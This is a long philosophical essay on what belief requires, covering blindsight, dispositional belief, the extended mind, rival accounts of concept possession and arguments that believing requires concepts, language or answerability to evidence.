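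The researchers then repeated the tests, but instead of answering "seen" or "guessed", SL rated her experience on a four-point scale that ran from no experience, through a brief glimpse, to a clear experience. This time she beat chance only when she reported some awareness. Her earlier "guesses" may have included faint glimpses that she did not count as seeing. *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) had already reached a similar conclusion about another patient, GR. Mazzi and colleagues thought that study's 33 trials, spread over 11 positions and three durations, were too few to settle the question.

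Some researchers suspect that blindsight in general is weak conscious vision combined with caution about saying that one saw something. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* presents this case without denying that real blindsight is possible. This view fits the reports in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, where all eight patients reported, at least occasionally, seeing or otherwise sensing something when stimuli appeared on their blind side. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials.

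But caution does not explain everything. *The nature of blindsight* describes evidence that patients are more sensitive when choosing between two stimuli than when saying whether there was one, even after mathematical corrections. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, the monkeys also showed a clear difference in sensitivity between the two kinds of task. A patient who was merely reluctant to say "yes" should not show this difference. SL's results are good evidence that her successes depended on faint experiences, but they do not show that every patient's did.

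Whether or not SL had a faint glimpse of the circle, she did not believe it was red when she answered "red". She gave that answer because she had to pick a colour, and her answers were wrong two times in five. If she was equally likely to be wrong about either colour, each answer conveyed about 0.03 bits on average, compared with 1 bit from someone who could see the circle properly.

A test of another patient, GY, bears more directly on integration. He could report what a stimulus showed without being aware of it, but he performed at chance when the task was to give the *opposite* answer, such as saying "right" if an arrow pointed left. Anyone who believed the arrow pointed left could combine that belief with the instruction and say "right". GY apparently could not use his information about the arrow even for this one-step inference.

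A patient might learn that their guesses are usually right, and then form beliefs about what is on the blind side. Smithies discusses this possibility in reply to a reader. The belief would be real, but the patient would have inferred it from knowing that they feel inclined to guess "X" and that such guesses are generally reliable.

The person who walks round the chair, and has no such evidence about themselves, therefore does not, by either of Stich's marks, believe that a chair is there. They do believe it by Stalnaker's definition, but this case suggests that one well-adapted movement is not enough to attribute a belief.

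### Belief and the disposition to believe

Stich relied on a distinction when he contrasted the maiden name with the pupils, and Robert Audi later examined it in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). Audi calls a standing belief dispositional. Someone who has only a disposition to believe has not yet formed the belief, but would form it on considering the matter. Byrne draws much the same line in his case against tacit beliefs.

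Audi (2019) argues in *Doxasticism* that perceptions and memories that bear information produce beliefs far less often than philosophers have supposed. A woman who crosses her kitchen to fill the kettle, for example, can see that there are more than two mugs on the rack, that the fruit bowl is lower than the toaster and that the tea towel is not on the floor. Audi holds that she may form hardly any of these beliefs as she walks in, whereas on a common view she forms them all. On his account, she is disposed to form them and would do so at once if someone asked. Dretske's observer of the crowd, by contrast, would have to count before forming the relevant belief.

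One advantage of this view is that the mind need not store what another glance can supply. But it also raises the question, which Audi takes up, of whether belief and desire can still explain intentional action if some of the information guiding it is not believed. Perhaps they can. The woman's beliefs could explain why she is filling the kettle, while perception guides her arm round the fruit bowl without her believing that it is in the way. Information could then guide behaviour without being believed, so guiding behaviour could not be what makes information a belief.

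Testing how many beliefs the woman has is hard, because asking her about the mugs is likely to produce the belief being tested for. Waiting until she has left the room does not solve the problem, because she may then answer from a remembered image of the kitchen, and on Audi's account a memory can hold information that the person has not formed a belief from.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some beliefs are stored outside the head. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down anything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Another character, Inga, hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes there too.

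Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the entry in his notebook does the same job as Inga's memory. The entry and his wish to see the exhibition together explain where he goes. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there. Clark and Chalmers do not say the same of every book on a person's shelves. Otto's notebook differs in that it is always at hand, he routinely consults it, he trusts it without checking, and he made the entry because he accepted it at the time.

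An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is *in the notebook*, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. In Audi's terms, before reading it he was only disposed to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers reply that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and that the extra step in the explanation is as pointless for Otto as for her. But the two cases are not quite alike, because Otto surely has beliefs about his notebook, since he would search the house if he lost it, while Inga can remember the address without thinking about her memory.

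Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that connecting something to a mind does not make it part of that mind, and that ink marks, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people give it to them. Dretske said the same of the blue ink on a map. Clark and Chalmers's defenders can answer that what matters is how Otto uses the marks, but then their case depends largely on how closely that use resembles remembering.

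Inga's information about the museum is better integrated, in Stich's sense, than Otto's. Suppose both of them hear on the radio that 53rd Street is closed. Inga may well realise that it will be hard to get to the museum. Otto will not, unless he happens to open the notebook at the right page. People also fail to connect things they remember, but Otto fails to connect any entry he has not just read. He is rather like Smithies's woman, who would judge that *r* is a rule whenever she considered it but drew no conclusions from it. Even if Smithies is right that she believes *r*, it is doubtful whether this supports the claim that Otto has a belief about where the museum is, because he has to look up the location and cannot judge it just by considering the question.

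## What having a concept requires

Evans held that information belongs to a person only when it serves as input to a system that thinks, reasons and applies concepts. How much this demands depends on what it takes to have a concept, and Byrne lists several of the many ways philosophers use that word. The concept of a dog might be a word in an inner language, a body of information about dogs, an ability to identify dogs, or the meaning that "dog" shares with the Italian "cane". Depending on the account, the claim that believing requires concepts may be almost trivial, or it may imply that only creatures that can talk have beliefs.

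According to Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, the parties agree that the components of an ordinary adult's conscious beliefs are concepts. For example, a driver who thinks that her left front tyre needs air is using the concepts of left, front and tyre. There is no consensus beyond such cases.

We can compare the accounts using four ways of classifying a disc as red. A photocell in a sorting machine closes a switch when a disc reflects mostly red light. A pigeon pecks the disc because it has been given grain for pecking red discs. A two-year-old points at it and says "red". An adult glances at it and believes that it is red.

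### Thinking of dogs as dogs

In *Having Concepts*, Fodor gives the least demanding account, on which having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs *as such*. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without knowing which animals those are. That does not show that the person has the concept of a dog, but thinking of those animals *as dogs* would.

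Byrne's thin notion of a concept, which he used to argue that bees have concepts, comes from this account. He ties it to belief by arguing that anyone who has any attitude towards dogs as such will have some beliefs about them, even if only that dogs are Martian robots. The account is also neutral on how the brain works. Fodor thinks that people have a language of thought and Dennett disagrees, but both can accept that people have the concept of a dog.

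On this account, belief requires concepts by definition, so the requirement can't help us find out what has beliefs. We would have to know that the pigeon believes something about red things as such before we could say it has the concept of red. The same goes for machines. If McCarthy's thermostat really believes the room is too cold, it has the concept of being too cold in this thin sense.

In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark object that Fodor's account allows for a creature that only reflects and never acts, whereas brains evolved to guide bodies. Fodor could agree about why brains evolved and still deny that having the concept of a dog consists in being able to do anything in particular with dogs. Quilty-Dunn agrees with Fodor that concepts are representations of a certain sort that in principle require no particular mental abilities.

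### Sorting and recognising

Fodor opposed *concept pragmatism*, his name for the view that having a concept consists in knowing certain things or knowing how to do certain things. Pragmatists count sorting among these abilities, so they think that having the concept of red is at least partly being able to tell red things from other things. Fodor says that psychologists routinely assume something like this when they test whether a creature has a concept.

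If sorting were enough, the photocell would have the concept of red. Dretske avoided that result by requiring the system to have learned what to respond to. Michael Tye, whose proposal Laurence and Margolis discuss, takes a concept to be a stored representation that someone can reliably use to recognise the same thing again. A shopper may be able to see the difference between two neighbouring reds on a paint chart but be unable to pick out one of them from memory the next day, so on his account the shopper has the concept of red but no concept of that exact shade.

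Laurence and Margolis doubt that this marks an important boundary. How a colour looks depends on the colours around it, so the same person may call a disc red against one background and purple against another. People therefore lack the concept of red if the standard of recognition is strict. By a looser standard the photocell may have it too, since its setting is in a sense stored, and it may well be more consistent than a person.

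Sorting also seems unnecessary for some beliefs. A colour-blind man may be unable to tell red from green, yet know that blood is red and that whatever is red is coloured. Fodor allows that there may be no fact of the matter about whether such a man has the concept of red. But it would be strange to deny that he *believes* that blood is red, so anyone who makes sorting essential to the concept has to give up the claim that believing blood is red requires having the concept of red. The concept of *and* raises a different difficulty, because there are no "ands" to sort.

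*Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004) argues that Fodor's own theory faces the same objections he raises against sorting accounts.

Shea (2022) points out that experiments on concepts mostly ask people to categorise something in front of them, but people also use concepts to work out what to do when nothing around them prompts the thought. For example, someone lying in the dark can decide to paint the kitchen red, whereas a photocell can't use its red state in any comparable way.

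### The Generality Constraint

Evans's official statement of his requirement is that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also have the resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which they have a conception. Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that this statement varies only the property, but that Evans says elsewhere that the object must vary too. With two objects and two properties, the possible thoughts form a grid of four.

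| | Red | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| **The cup** | The cup is red | The cup is wet |
| **The ball** | The ball is red | The ball is wet |

Someone who can think that the cup is red and that the ball is wet must also be able to think that the cup is wet and that the ball is red. They need not believe either thought or ever have had it. Ten concepts of objects and ten of properties can be combined into a hundred such thoughts.

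A device with two lamps, one that lights when the cup is red and one that lights when the ball is wet, carries both pieces of information but has no state for the ball being red. An engineer could add lamps for the ball being red and the cup being wet, but that still wouldn't satisfy Evans, who took each thought to be an exercise of several abilities. On his view, thinking that the cup is red and thinking that the ball is red both use the same ability to think of things as red.

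In *The nonconceptual content of experience*, Crane explains why beliefs need such a common element. Someone who believes that the cup is red, that the ball is red and that the cup is not the ball will be disposed to believe that at least two things are red. The inference is valid only because "red" makes the same contribution to the first two beliefs. If each belief were a single unstructured state, nothing about the beliefs themselves would explain why the conclusion follows. For Crane, concepts just are the parts of beliefs that matter to inference. He leaves open how the brain produces the inferences, and it could in principle look up the answers in an enormous table.

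Philosophers disagree about how freely a thinker must be able to recombine concepts. Evans excluded combinations that mix categories, so a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. Others see no reason for this limit. Anyone told that Caesar is a prime number could infer that at least one prime number crossed the Rubicon, which suggests that they have grasped a thought, however absurd.

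Even without such oddities, people probably cannot think every thought that their concepts would allow. Evans wrote that the constraint might be "an ideal", to which human thinking only approximately conforms. Clapp and Duhau argue that it has no definite force until someone settles what counts as being able to have a thought, what having it involves, and how many of the combinations a thinker must manage. Ordinary people probably fail a standard that is strict on all three points, while one that is lenient on all three is close to trivial. *The generality of particular thought* likewise rejects a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

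Philosophers now use the constraint to test whether a creature has concepts, or even a mind. *Invertebrate Minds* describes a view on which only creatures that satisfy the constraint have minds. Carruthers (2012) replies in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* that the versions worth accepting support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), however, argues in *Do honeybees have concepts?* that honeybees do not satisfy the constraint.

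Whether pigeons pass the test is also disputed. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* responds to an argument that pigeons' representations of size and amount fail it, and suggests that they might have rough "numerical-ish" concepts that pass. For the pigeon at the disc, the question is whether it can also represent a grain or a perch as red. If it only links red discs with pecking, it has no better claim to a concept than the device with two lamps.

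Failing a test that ordinary adults also fail can hardly show that pigeons have no concepts. It seems more reasonable to require that a creature be able to recombine the things it can already think about in many ways, and to accept that having concepts is a matter of degree.

### Peacocke's possession conditions

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) proposes that a correct account of what it is to possess a concept determines everything there is to that concept. Fodor, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books (*Unpacking a dog*), notes that one could satisfy this trivially by saying that the concept *C* is the one people possess when they possess *C*. Peacocke wants more informative conditions.

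His account of *and* shows what he has in mind. To have this concept, a thinker must find certain inferences compelling without needing any further reason for them:

- from *P* and *Q*, taken separately, to "*P* and *Q*";
- from "*P* and *Q*" to *P*;
- from "*P* and *Q*" to *Q*.

The concept *or* doesn't fit, because nobody should infer *P* from "*P* or *Q*".

The concept of red is harder to explain, because the natural account is circular. It says that people have the concept if they judge things to be red when those things look red to them, and "looks red" already contains "red". Smith, in *Peacocke on red and red′*, describes how Peacocke avoids this. Peacocke uses "red′" for the property that a visual experience has when something looks red. Roughly, someone has the concept of red if they are disposed to judge that a thing is red when they see it in normal conditions and it fills a red′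 part of their visual field. They must also be disposed to apply the concept to things they can't see, if they take those things to have whatever makes red things look that way.

A person can meet this condition without having the concept of red′, just as a person can see without having the concept of a zero-crossing. The experience could have the property even if nobody had a word for it, so the account isn't circular just because we would naturally introduce the term "red′" by mentioning how red things look.

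The photocell fails Peacocke's condition because it has no visual experience. The pigeon presumably sees the disc, but it is unclear whether it *judges* anything or merely pecks. The child seems to judge that the disc is red, although she may have no settled view about what colour her cup is when the light is off.

Fodor objects to conditions of this kind when they involve inference. One such condition is that having the concept of a tree requires being ready to infer that if something is a tree, it is a plant. If every inference a person would make about trees is part of having the concept, hardly any two people share it, because nearly everyone has some eccentric belief about trees. Two people who seem to disagree about trees would then be using different concepts. If only some inferences count, we need a principle that separates those that belong to the concept from those that merely reflect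 what people believe. Fodor, like W. V. Quine before him, thinks nobody has found one.

This is less convincing for *and*, where the list of inferences is short and seems right, than for ordinary nouns. Crane suggests that a belief is arguably not about cheese unless the believer believes that cheese comes from milk. Yet a child who has no idea where cheese comes from can surely believe that there is cheese in her sandwich. In *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, Verdejo (2018) accepts that having a concept is meeting its possession condition, but argues that this does not require fully understanding the concept. That would allow the child to have the concept of cheese, though it leaves open how much she may get wrong.

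### Giving reasons

The most demanding account comes from Wilfrid Sellars, who placed knowledge in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify, and are able to justify, what they say. Robert Brandom illustrates the idea with a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but Brandom compares it to a thermostat that turns on the furnace when a room is cold. He argues that someone who applies the concept of red also knows what follows from a thing's being red, what would be evidence for it and what would rule it out, and so can give and ask for reasons when saying that something is red.

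The parrot does seem to lack the concept, but Brandom's explanation conflates its inability to draw conclusions from the disc's being red with its inability to defend the claim that the disc is red. Laurence and Margolis argue that many animals process what they detect in quite elaborate ways before they act, so these animals are unlike the thermostat even though they can't defend anything. They also cite Hilary Kornblith's point that people in some cultures and periods would have thought it unseemly to discuss one another's reasons for using a word, and they certainly had concepts. Brandom could answer that such people were able to give reasons and chose not to, but he couldn't say the same of a pigeon.

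Bermúdez and Macpherson offer an argument that concepts depend on language:

1. To have a concept, one must recognise that some circumstances give good reasons for judgements that involve it, and that some inferences with it are legitimate.
2. So one must be able to tell justified inferences from unjustified ones.
3. Nobody can do this who cannot give any justifications at all.
4. Giving justifications means putting reasons into words.
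5. So only creatures with a language have concepts.

They concede that a person may be justified in making an inference without being able to justify it. They require only that the person can justify some inferences.

The third step is the doubtful one. Suppose a child thinks that her cup is in the cupboard because she saw her father carry it that way. She then notices that he was carrying a bowl, and looks elsewhere. She has dropped a conclusion once she lost the evidence for it, even if she couldn't say why. Bermúdez and Macpherson would call this mere sensitivity to whether the inference is true to the facts, and would say that a concept requires sensitivity to reasons. But if an older child differs only in being able to explain herself, it is hard to see why having the concept of a cup should require that ability.

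Byrne makes the related point that a belief can be at fault because it is false or because the evidence is against it, even if the believer can't justify what they say or can't say anything. John McDowell holds that believers must be answerable to criticism, but Byrne observes that someone can be answerable to criticism without being able to respond to it.

The account also makes it hard to explain how anyone acquires a concept. McDowell holds that children acquire concepts when they learn a language, because the language already contains rational connections for them to take up. Laurence and Margolis reply that the sounds contain no such connections until someone interprets them, so being surrounded by speech isn't enough. If a child needs the ability to appreciate reasons in order to learn a language, she can't get that ability from learning one. McDowell might say that the two abilities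 grow together, but then a two-year-old would have concepts to some degree, and there would be no sharp line between having concepts and lacking them.

### Who has the concept of red?

The table gives the verdict that each account most naturally supports.

| Account | Photocell | Pigeon | Two-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of things as red | No (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | Yes | Yes |
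| Sorting and recognising | Yes (disputed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generality Constraint | No | Yes (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | Yes (disputed) |
| Peacocke's conditions | No | No (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | Yes |
| Giving reasons | No | No | No (disputed) | Yes |

Whether the adult meets the Generality Constraint is in dispute only if the constraint has no limits. The last column would be different for a colour-blind adult, who can give reasons and recombine his thoughts but fails the sorting test and probably Peacocke's. So someone who meets a harder standard doesn't always meet the easier ones.

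On Brandom's account, the pigeon clearly lacks the concept of red. But anyone who concludes that it has no belief about the disc's colour has to explain why being unable to defend a claim about the disc prevents the pigeon from taking the disc to be red.

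## Does believing require concepts? The main arguments

Someone who says the pigeon has no belief about the disc's colour because it lacks the concept of red assumes that believing requires concepts. Byrne's thin notion of a concept makes this assumption true by definition. Four arguments might support it on more demanding accounts of concepts. They concern how we describe beliefs, how beliefs combine in reasoning, what surprise involves, and how beliefs respond to evidence.

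### Describing things as the believer takes them to be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the appeal of the conceptual constraint, the rule that we should describe a belief using only the believer's concepts, to two ideas. They can serve as the premises of an argument:

1. A description of what someone believes must be as faithful as possible to how that person takes things to be.
2. How a person takes things to be, in believing something, depends on the concepts that the person has.
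3. So a correct description of a belief uses only concepts that the believer has.
4. So nobody has a belief without having the concepts needed to describe it.

Stalnaker in effect rejects the demand for faithfulness. For him, contents are sets of possible worlds, so it doesn't matter which words or concepts we use to pick them out. In this sense, no content is conceptual. Most philosophers think that water is H₂O in every possible world. If so, a toddler's belief that there is water in her cup has the same content as the belief that there is H₂O in it. It is then just as correct to say that she believes there is H₂O in her cup, even though she has no concept of hydrogen.

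This has a drawback, because we often describe beliefs to explain what people do. The toddler will reach for the cup if someone tells her there is water in it, but not if they tell her there is H₂O in it. To explain the difference, we have to describe what she believes in a way that is faithful to how she thinks. Stalnaker can reply, as he does about theorems, that the difference lies in the words.

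Many philosophers who believe in nonconceptual content accept the demand for faithfulness but deny that concepts always determine how someone takes things to be. Their main examples come from perception. After you stare at a waterfall for a while, a rock beside it seems both to move and to stay where it is. Crane argued that this experience has contradictory content and that no conceptual content could be contradictory in this way, though others disputed this. Even if he is right, the example does not refute the premise about believing, because nobody who understands the illusion believes that the rock is both moving and not moving.

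Whether the premise is true of beliefs depends on what a concept is. If a concept is whatever lets a thinker think of things in a certain way, the premise is nearly trivial, and a dog that takes things to be any way at all has concepts. If having a concept means being able to give reasons in words, we need an argument that nothing else could determine how the dog takes things to be, and the demand for faithful descriptions doesn't provide one.

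The conclusion also restricts how we may describe beliefs more than it restricts who may have them. Perhaps no English word matches the way the dog thinks of its owner, so every English report of its belief is slightly wrong. The dog could still have a belief, but we would have reason to choose our words carefully, or to say openly that they are ours and not the dog's.

### Needing concepts and being made of them

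Even if Stalnaker is right that no content is conceptual, believing might require concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Heck, who found an ambiguity in the work of Evans and his successors. These philosophers held that what people can believe depends on their concepts, whereas what they can perceive does not. This is a claim about what someone needs in order to be in each kind of state, and it doesn't show that the states have different kinds of content.

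On the *content view*, believing requires concepts because the content of a belief is made up of concepts, while the content of a perception is not. On the *state view*, beliefs and perceptions may have the same kind of content, which may even be a set of possible worlds, but nobody can have a belief without the concepts needed to specify its content. The Brains Blog compares this to opening a German bank account. You need an address to open one, but we can't learn what is in the account from that requirement. Likewise, someone might need certain concepts to believe something without those concepts being part of what they believe.

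The state view fits the ordinary thought that people often believe exactly what they see. For example, a woman looks out of the window, sees that the sun is shining, and believes it. On the content view, her belief has a different kind of content from her experience, so we need to explain how she gets from the experience to the belief. McDowell argues that experience could not justify a belief unless both had the same kind of content, though other philosophers disagree.

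José Luis Bermúdez objects that the state view doesn't explain why only beliefs should require concepts if beliefs and perceptions have the same kind of content. Perceptions are conscious experiences and beliefs need not be, but it is unclear what that has to do with concepts. Beliefs also play a different role in the mind, but that isn't enough unless we can say why the role requires concepts. Bermúdez thinks the natural explanation is that beliefs have a different kind of content, which would mean that the state view depends on the content view.

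Josefa Toribio reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a description of a state's content must be faithful to how the creature takes the world to be, which depends on what the creature's mind can do. So if a creature can be in a state without having any concepts, it would be wrong to describe that state's content as made of concepts. Showing that perceiving does not require concepts therefore also shows something about what is perceived.

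If Bermúdez and Toribio are right, the two views are either both true or both false. But Toribio's argument won't persuade Stalnaker, who rejects its starting point. Bermúdez's challenge still applies to Stalnaker if he wants to say that believing requires concepts. He would have to explain why it does without appealing to a special kind of content, and the most promising explanation would draw on the use of beliefs in reasoning.

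The person who walks round a chair without acknowledging it has the concept of a chair, so which concepts they have does not distinguish their visual state from a belief. A post on the Brains Blog proposes asking instead whether being in the state involves *using* the concept. The person uses the concept of a chair when they sincerely say that there is no chair in the corridor, but probably not when their visual system steers them round it.

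### Combining beliefs in reasoning

Crane's example of the red cup and the red ball, from which someone infers that at least two things are red, belongs to an argument with these steps:

1. Beliefs combine in reasoning to produce further beliefs.
2. They can do so only if they have parts that recur from one belief to another.
3. These recurring parts are concepts.
4. So believing requires concepts.

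Crane supports the claim that beliefs combine by arguing that nobody could have just one belief. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious must also believe that it is edible, because otherwise it would be hard to say that the belief was about being nutritious. He then draws on an 1896 letter by the logician Gottlob Frege to argue that beliefs have parts that recur. Frege wrote that people can communicate as long as whole sentences have a meaning, but that in an inference the same expression has to occur twice with the same meaning. Crane thinks that beliefs likewise need parts because we reason with them. If they only had to represent facts, each could be a single unit that was true or false as a whole.

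Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can have reasons for what it does even if those reasons are bound to certain contexts. For example, a monkey might work out from two fights which of its companions is the strongest, but be unable to reason in the same way about which of three trees has the most fruit. If the monkey has beliefs about its companions, those beliefs need parts that recur in its other beliefs about companions, but the monkey need not be able to use those parts in thinking about trees.

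Stalnaker could resist the claim that combining beliefs requires them to have parts. Suppose we care only about whether the cup is red and whether the ball is red, so that there are four kinds of possible world. Two kinds are compatible with the belief that the cup is red, and two with the belief that the ball is red. Only one kind is compatible with both beliefs, and in worlds of that kind at least two things are red. This explains why the conclusion follows while treating each belief as an undivided set of worlds.

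But the account in terms of worlds doesn't explain why a person who can draw this conclusion about red things can usually draw the same conclusion about wet things or broken things. If beliefs have parts, this is easy to explain, because the person makes the same inference with one part replaced. The account also faces the problem of logical omniscience. It implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but people often believe two things for years before they put them together.

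Maps provide another reply. A walker marks a church north of the river on her map, and later marks a pub north of the church. The map now shows the pub north of the river, though she never marked that separately and the map contains no sentences. Bees seem to build mental maps of their surroundings, and they add the distance and direction of food, which they learn from other bees' dances. If a bee's map already shows a lake, adding the food may show whether it is beyond the lake.

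Maps support only some inferences. A map can show the pub next to the church, or next to the station, but it is hard to see how it could show that the pub is next to one or the other without showing which. It also has no obvious way to show that the bridge will be closed if it rains. A mind that used only maps could therefore work out routes, but not much of what people work out in words.

The reply from maps is also compatible with much of Crane's view. The walker could have put the same pub symbol anywhere on the map, and a church symbol where the pub symbol is. So a map has parts that can be reused and recombined, though they are not arranged like the words in a sentence. If concepts are simply the parts of beliefs that matter to inference, the symbols on a mental map might be concepts. Maps therefore give us little reason to deny that reasoning requires concepts in Crane's sense, even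 though they are a good reason to deny that it requires sentences in the head.

The remaining premise, that the recurring parts are concepts, can't be true of recurring parts in general. The visual states that Marr described repeatedly represent zero-crossings, yet perceivers need not have the concept of a zero-crossing. Crane answers that concepts are the parts that matter to inferences among a thinker's *beliefs*. Perceptions don't combine in this way. Someone who sees a table's colour on one visit and its shape on another can infer that it is brown and rectangular, but the result is a belief, not a third perception.

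So the argument works fairly well if a concept is a part of a belief that a thinker can reuse in other beliefs, which is close to a moderate version of the Generality Constraint. It also gives the state view an answer to Bermúdez, since it explains why beliefs require concepts by appealing to what people do with their beliefs. But it does not show that a believer has to speak or give reasons. It gives reason to deny beliefs to the device with two lamps and to a pigeon that merely links red discs with pecking, but not to a pigeon that can put the information that something is red to several uses.

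### The coin in the pocket

Davidson argues that a believer must have one particular concept, the concept of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of three arguments he gives against attributing thought to animals, and Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers it the strongest.

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), imagines believing that he has a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. Someone with no opinion about whether there was a coin there would not be surprised to find none, so surprise requires belief. Davidson thinks it also requires something more. It is not enough to believe that there is a coin and then to stop believing it. To be surprised, and not just startled, he has to be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he has found. That involves thinking that his earlier belief was false, which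 is a belief about a belief. The argument is then:

1. Whoever has beliefs can be surprised.
2. Whoever can be surprised has the concept of belief.
3. Whoever has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So whoever has beliefs has a language.

The claim that believers can be surprised is plausible because most beliefs could turn out to be wrong. Some can't, such as the belief that one is awake, but Davidson needs only the claim that a believer can be surprised about at least one thing. A more serious worry is that a creature might correct its mistakes without being surprised by them. A dog goes to its bowl, finds it empty and wanders off. It seems to have expected food and then stopped expecting it, but it may not have noticed any contrast between the two. The dog may well be capable of surprise if any reaction to a disappointed expectation counts, but if surprise requires the awareness that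 Davidson describes, we need a reason to think that every believer is capable of it.

The next step is doubtful because surprise does not seem to need a thought about one's own belief. Davidson could be surprised while thinking only "There's no coin here after all", which is about his pocket, without also thinking "I was wrong to believe that there was a coin here", which is about his belief. His mind would have to compare how he expected the pocket to be with how it is, but a comparison can use two representations without representing either of them *as* a representation. A supermarket self-checkout compares the expected weight of the scanned shopping with the weight on the scale, and calls an assistant if they differ. The machine is presumably not surprised, but it detects the mismatch without representing its own states.

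Everyday surprise often seems to work like this too. A woman opens her front door and finds the hall full of balloons. She is surprised at once and thinks about what she had believed only afterwards. If someone asks her what that was, she may have to think before answering that she had believed the hall was empty.

Roskies appeals to experiments on infants. In one that Karen Wynn published in 1992, infants as young as five months saw a toy go behind a screen, followed by a second toy. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other versions tested addition and subtraction with up to three objects. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that the infants, who were too young to talk, expected something else. They have found similar results with monkeys, which never learn to talk.

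Longer looking is indirect evidence, and Davidson could say that the infants were startled rather than surprised. But the sight of a toy alone could not have startled them, since they had just seen one. Something in them must have registered that the scene differed from what they expected. Roskies concludes that infants who trust their eyes over their expectation have a minimal grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. That seems generous, since the checkout also uses the scale's reading over the expected weight. But if the infants' reaction does show that they have the concept of belief, then having that concept doesn't require language. If the reaction is real surprise without the concept, then surprise doesn't require the concept. Davidson can only insist that it isn't real surprise, and he would then still have to explain why every believer should be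 capable of real surprise.

Roskies also considers what happens if the concept of belief is more demanding. Psychologists often test whether children have the concept with stories in which someone puts an object in one place and another person moves it while they are away. Until they are about four, most children say that the first person will look where the object really is. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be absurd to deny that they have beliefs. If passing this test is necessary for having the concept, people can have beliefs without the concept. Other experiments measure where infants look, and suggest that they understand false beliefs before they can speak much. The interpretation of these results is open to dispute, but if infants do understand false beliefs, the concept does not depend on language.

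An intermediate possibility is that the concept of belief requires only the ability to attribute mental states to others. Roskies cites evidence that low-ranking primates go for food near a dominant male only when he can't see it. This suggests they keep track of what he sees, but doesn't show that they think of him as having *beliefs*. Roskies admits that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs to others, and that doing so might require language. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others to have any itself.

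Davidson connects the concept of belief with language because he thinks that the concept depends on the idea of objective truth and that people get this idea from communicating. Ludwig explains in *Triangulation Triangulated* that Davidson compares this to surveying. A person who can't move can see which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is. A surveyor can work out the distance by sighting the tree from two points. Similarly, when two people respond to the same object and to each other, each can discover that the other takes things differently, and so learn that how things are doesn't depend on how anyone takes them to be.

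This could be how people usually learn that they can be wrong. But Roskies points out that nothing in the story requires speech. Two people carrying a sofa through a doorway respond to each other and to the sofa, and soon find out whether they disagree about its width. She also objects that the story starts too late, because I can't compare my view of the tree with yours unless I already treat you as part of a world outside my mind. Davidson admitted that he could not show that communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth, though he said he had no idea what else could be its source.

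Roskies thinks the argument seems convincing because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between its two claims. The claim that believers have the concept is plausible if having it means only being able to register when things are not as they expected, while the claim that the concept requires language is plausible if having it means being able to think about beliefs as such. No single meaning makes both claims plausible.

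The coin example does illustrate a more reflective kind of belief, in which a person can think "I may be wrong about the coin" and decide to check before relying on it. This ability requires the concept of belief, and perhaps language too. Lehrer required something similar for knowledge, but it is not obviously needed to believe that there is a coin in one's pocket.

### Answering to evidence

The last argument comes from the tradition of Sellars and of McDowell, who treats judging as a free and responsible use of concepts. One version of it is:

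1. Beliefs are answerable to evidence.
2. A creature's states are answerable to evidence only if it can recognise reasons as reasons.
3. Recognising reasons as reasons requires concepts.
4. So believing requires concepts.

"Answerable" could mean that beliefs *ought* to follow the evidence or that they *do*. Byrne accepts something like the first claim. A belief formed by reading tea leaves has something wrong with it even if it happens to be true. But he doesn't think every belief needs evidence. Someone who sees a dark spot moving may simply know that it is moving. If that knowledge had to rest on evidence about how things appear, we could ask what evidence supports the claim about appearances, and so on without end.

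Byrne rejects the second claim. Tamar Gendler describes a man hanging in a cage who trembles despite convincing evidence that he is safe. She argues that he doesn't believe he is in danger, because beliefs change when the evidence changes and his reaction does not. Byrne replies that beliefs *should* change with the evidence, but people sometimes hold on to them despite decisive evidence. The reaction's resistance to evidence therefore doesn't show that the man lacks the belief that he is in danger. Whether he has it remains open, and his belief that he is safe may explain much of what he says and does.

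This reply doesn't work against a weaker requirement. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores argues that anyone who believes something must have the *capacity* to update that belief rationally in response to evidence. A good swimmer doesn't lose the capacity to swim when someone ties her hands. Similarly, a believer may have the capacity to respond to evidence even when distraction, fear or wishful thinking interferes with it, or *masks* it, in Flores's term.

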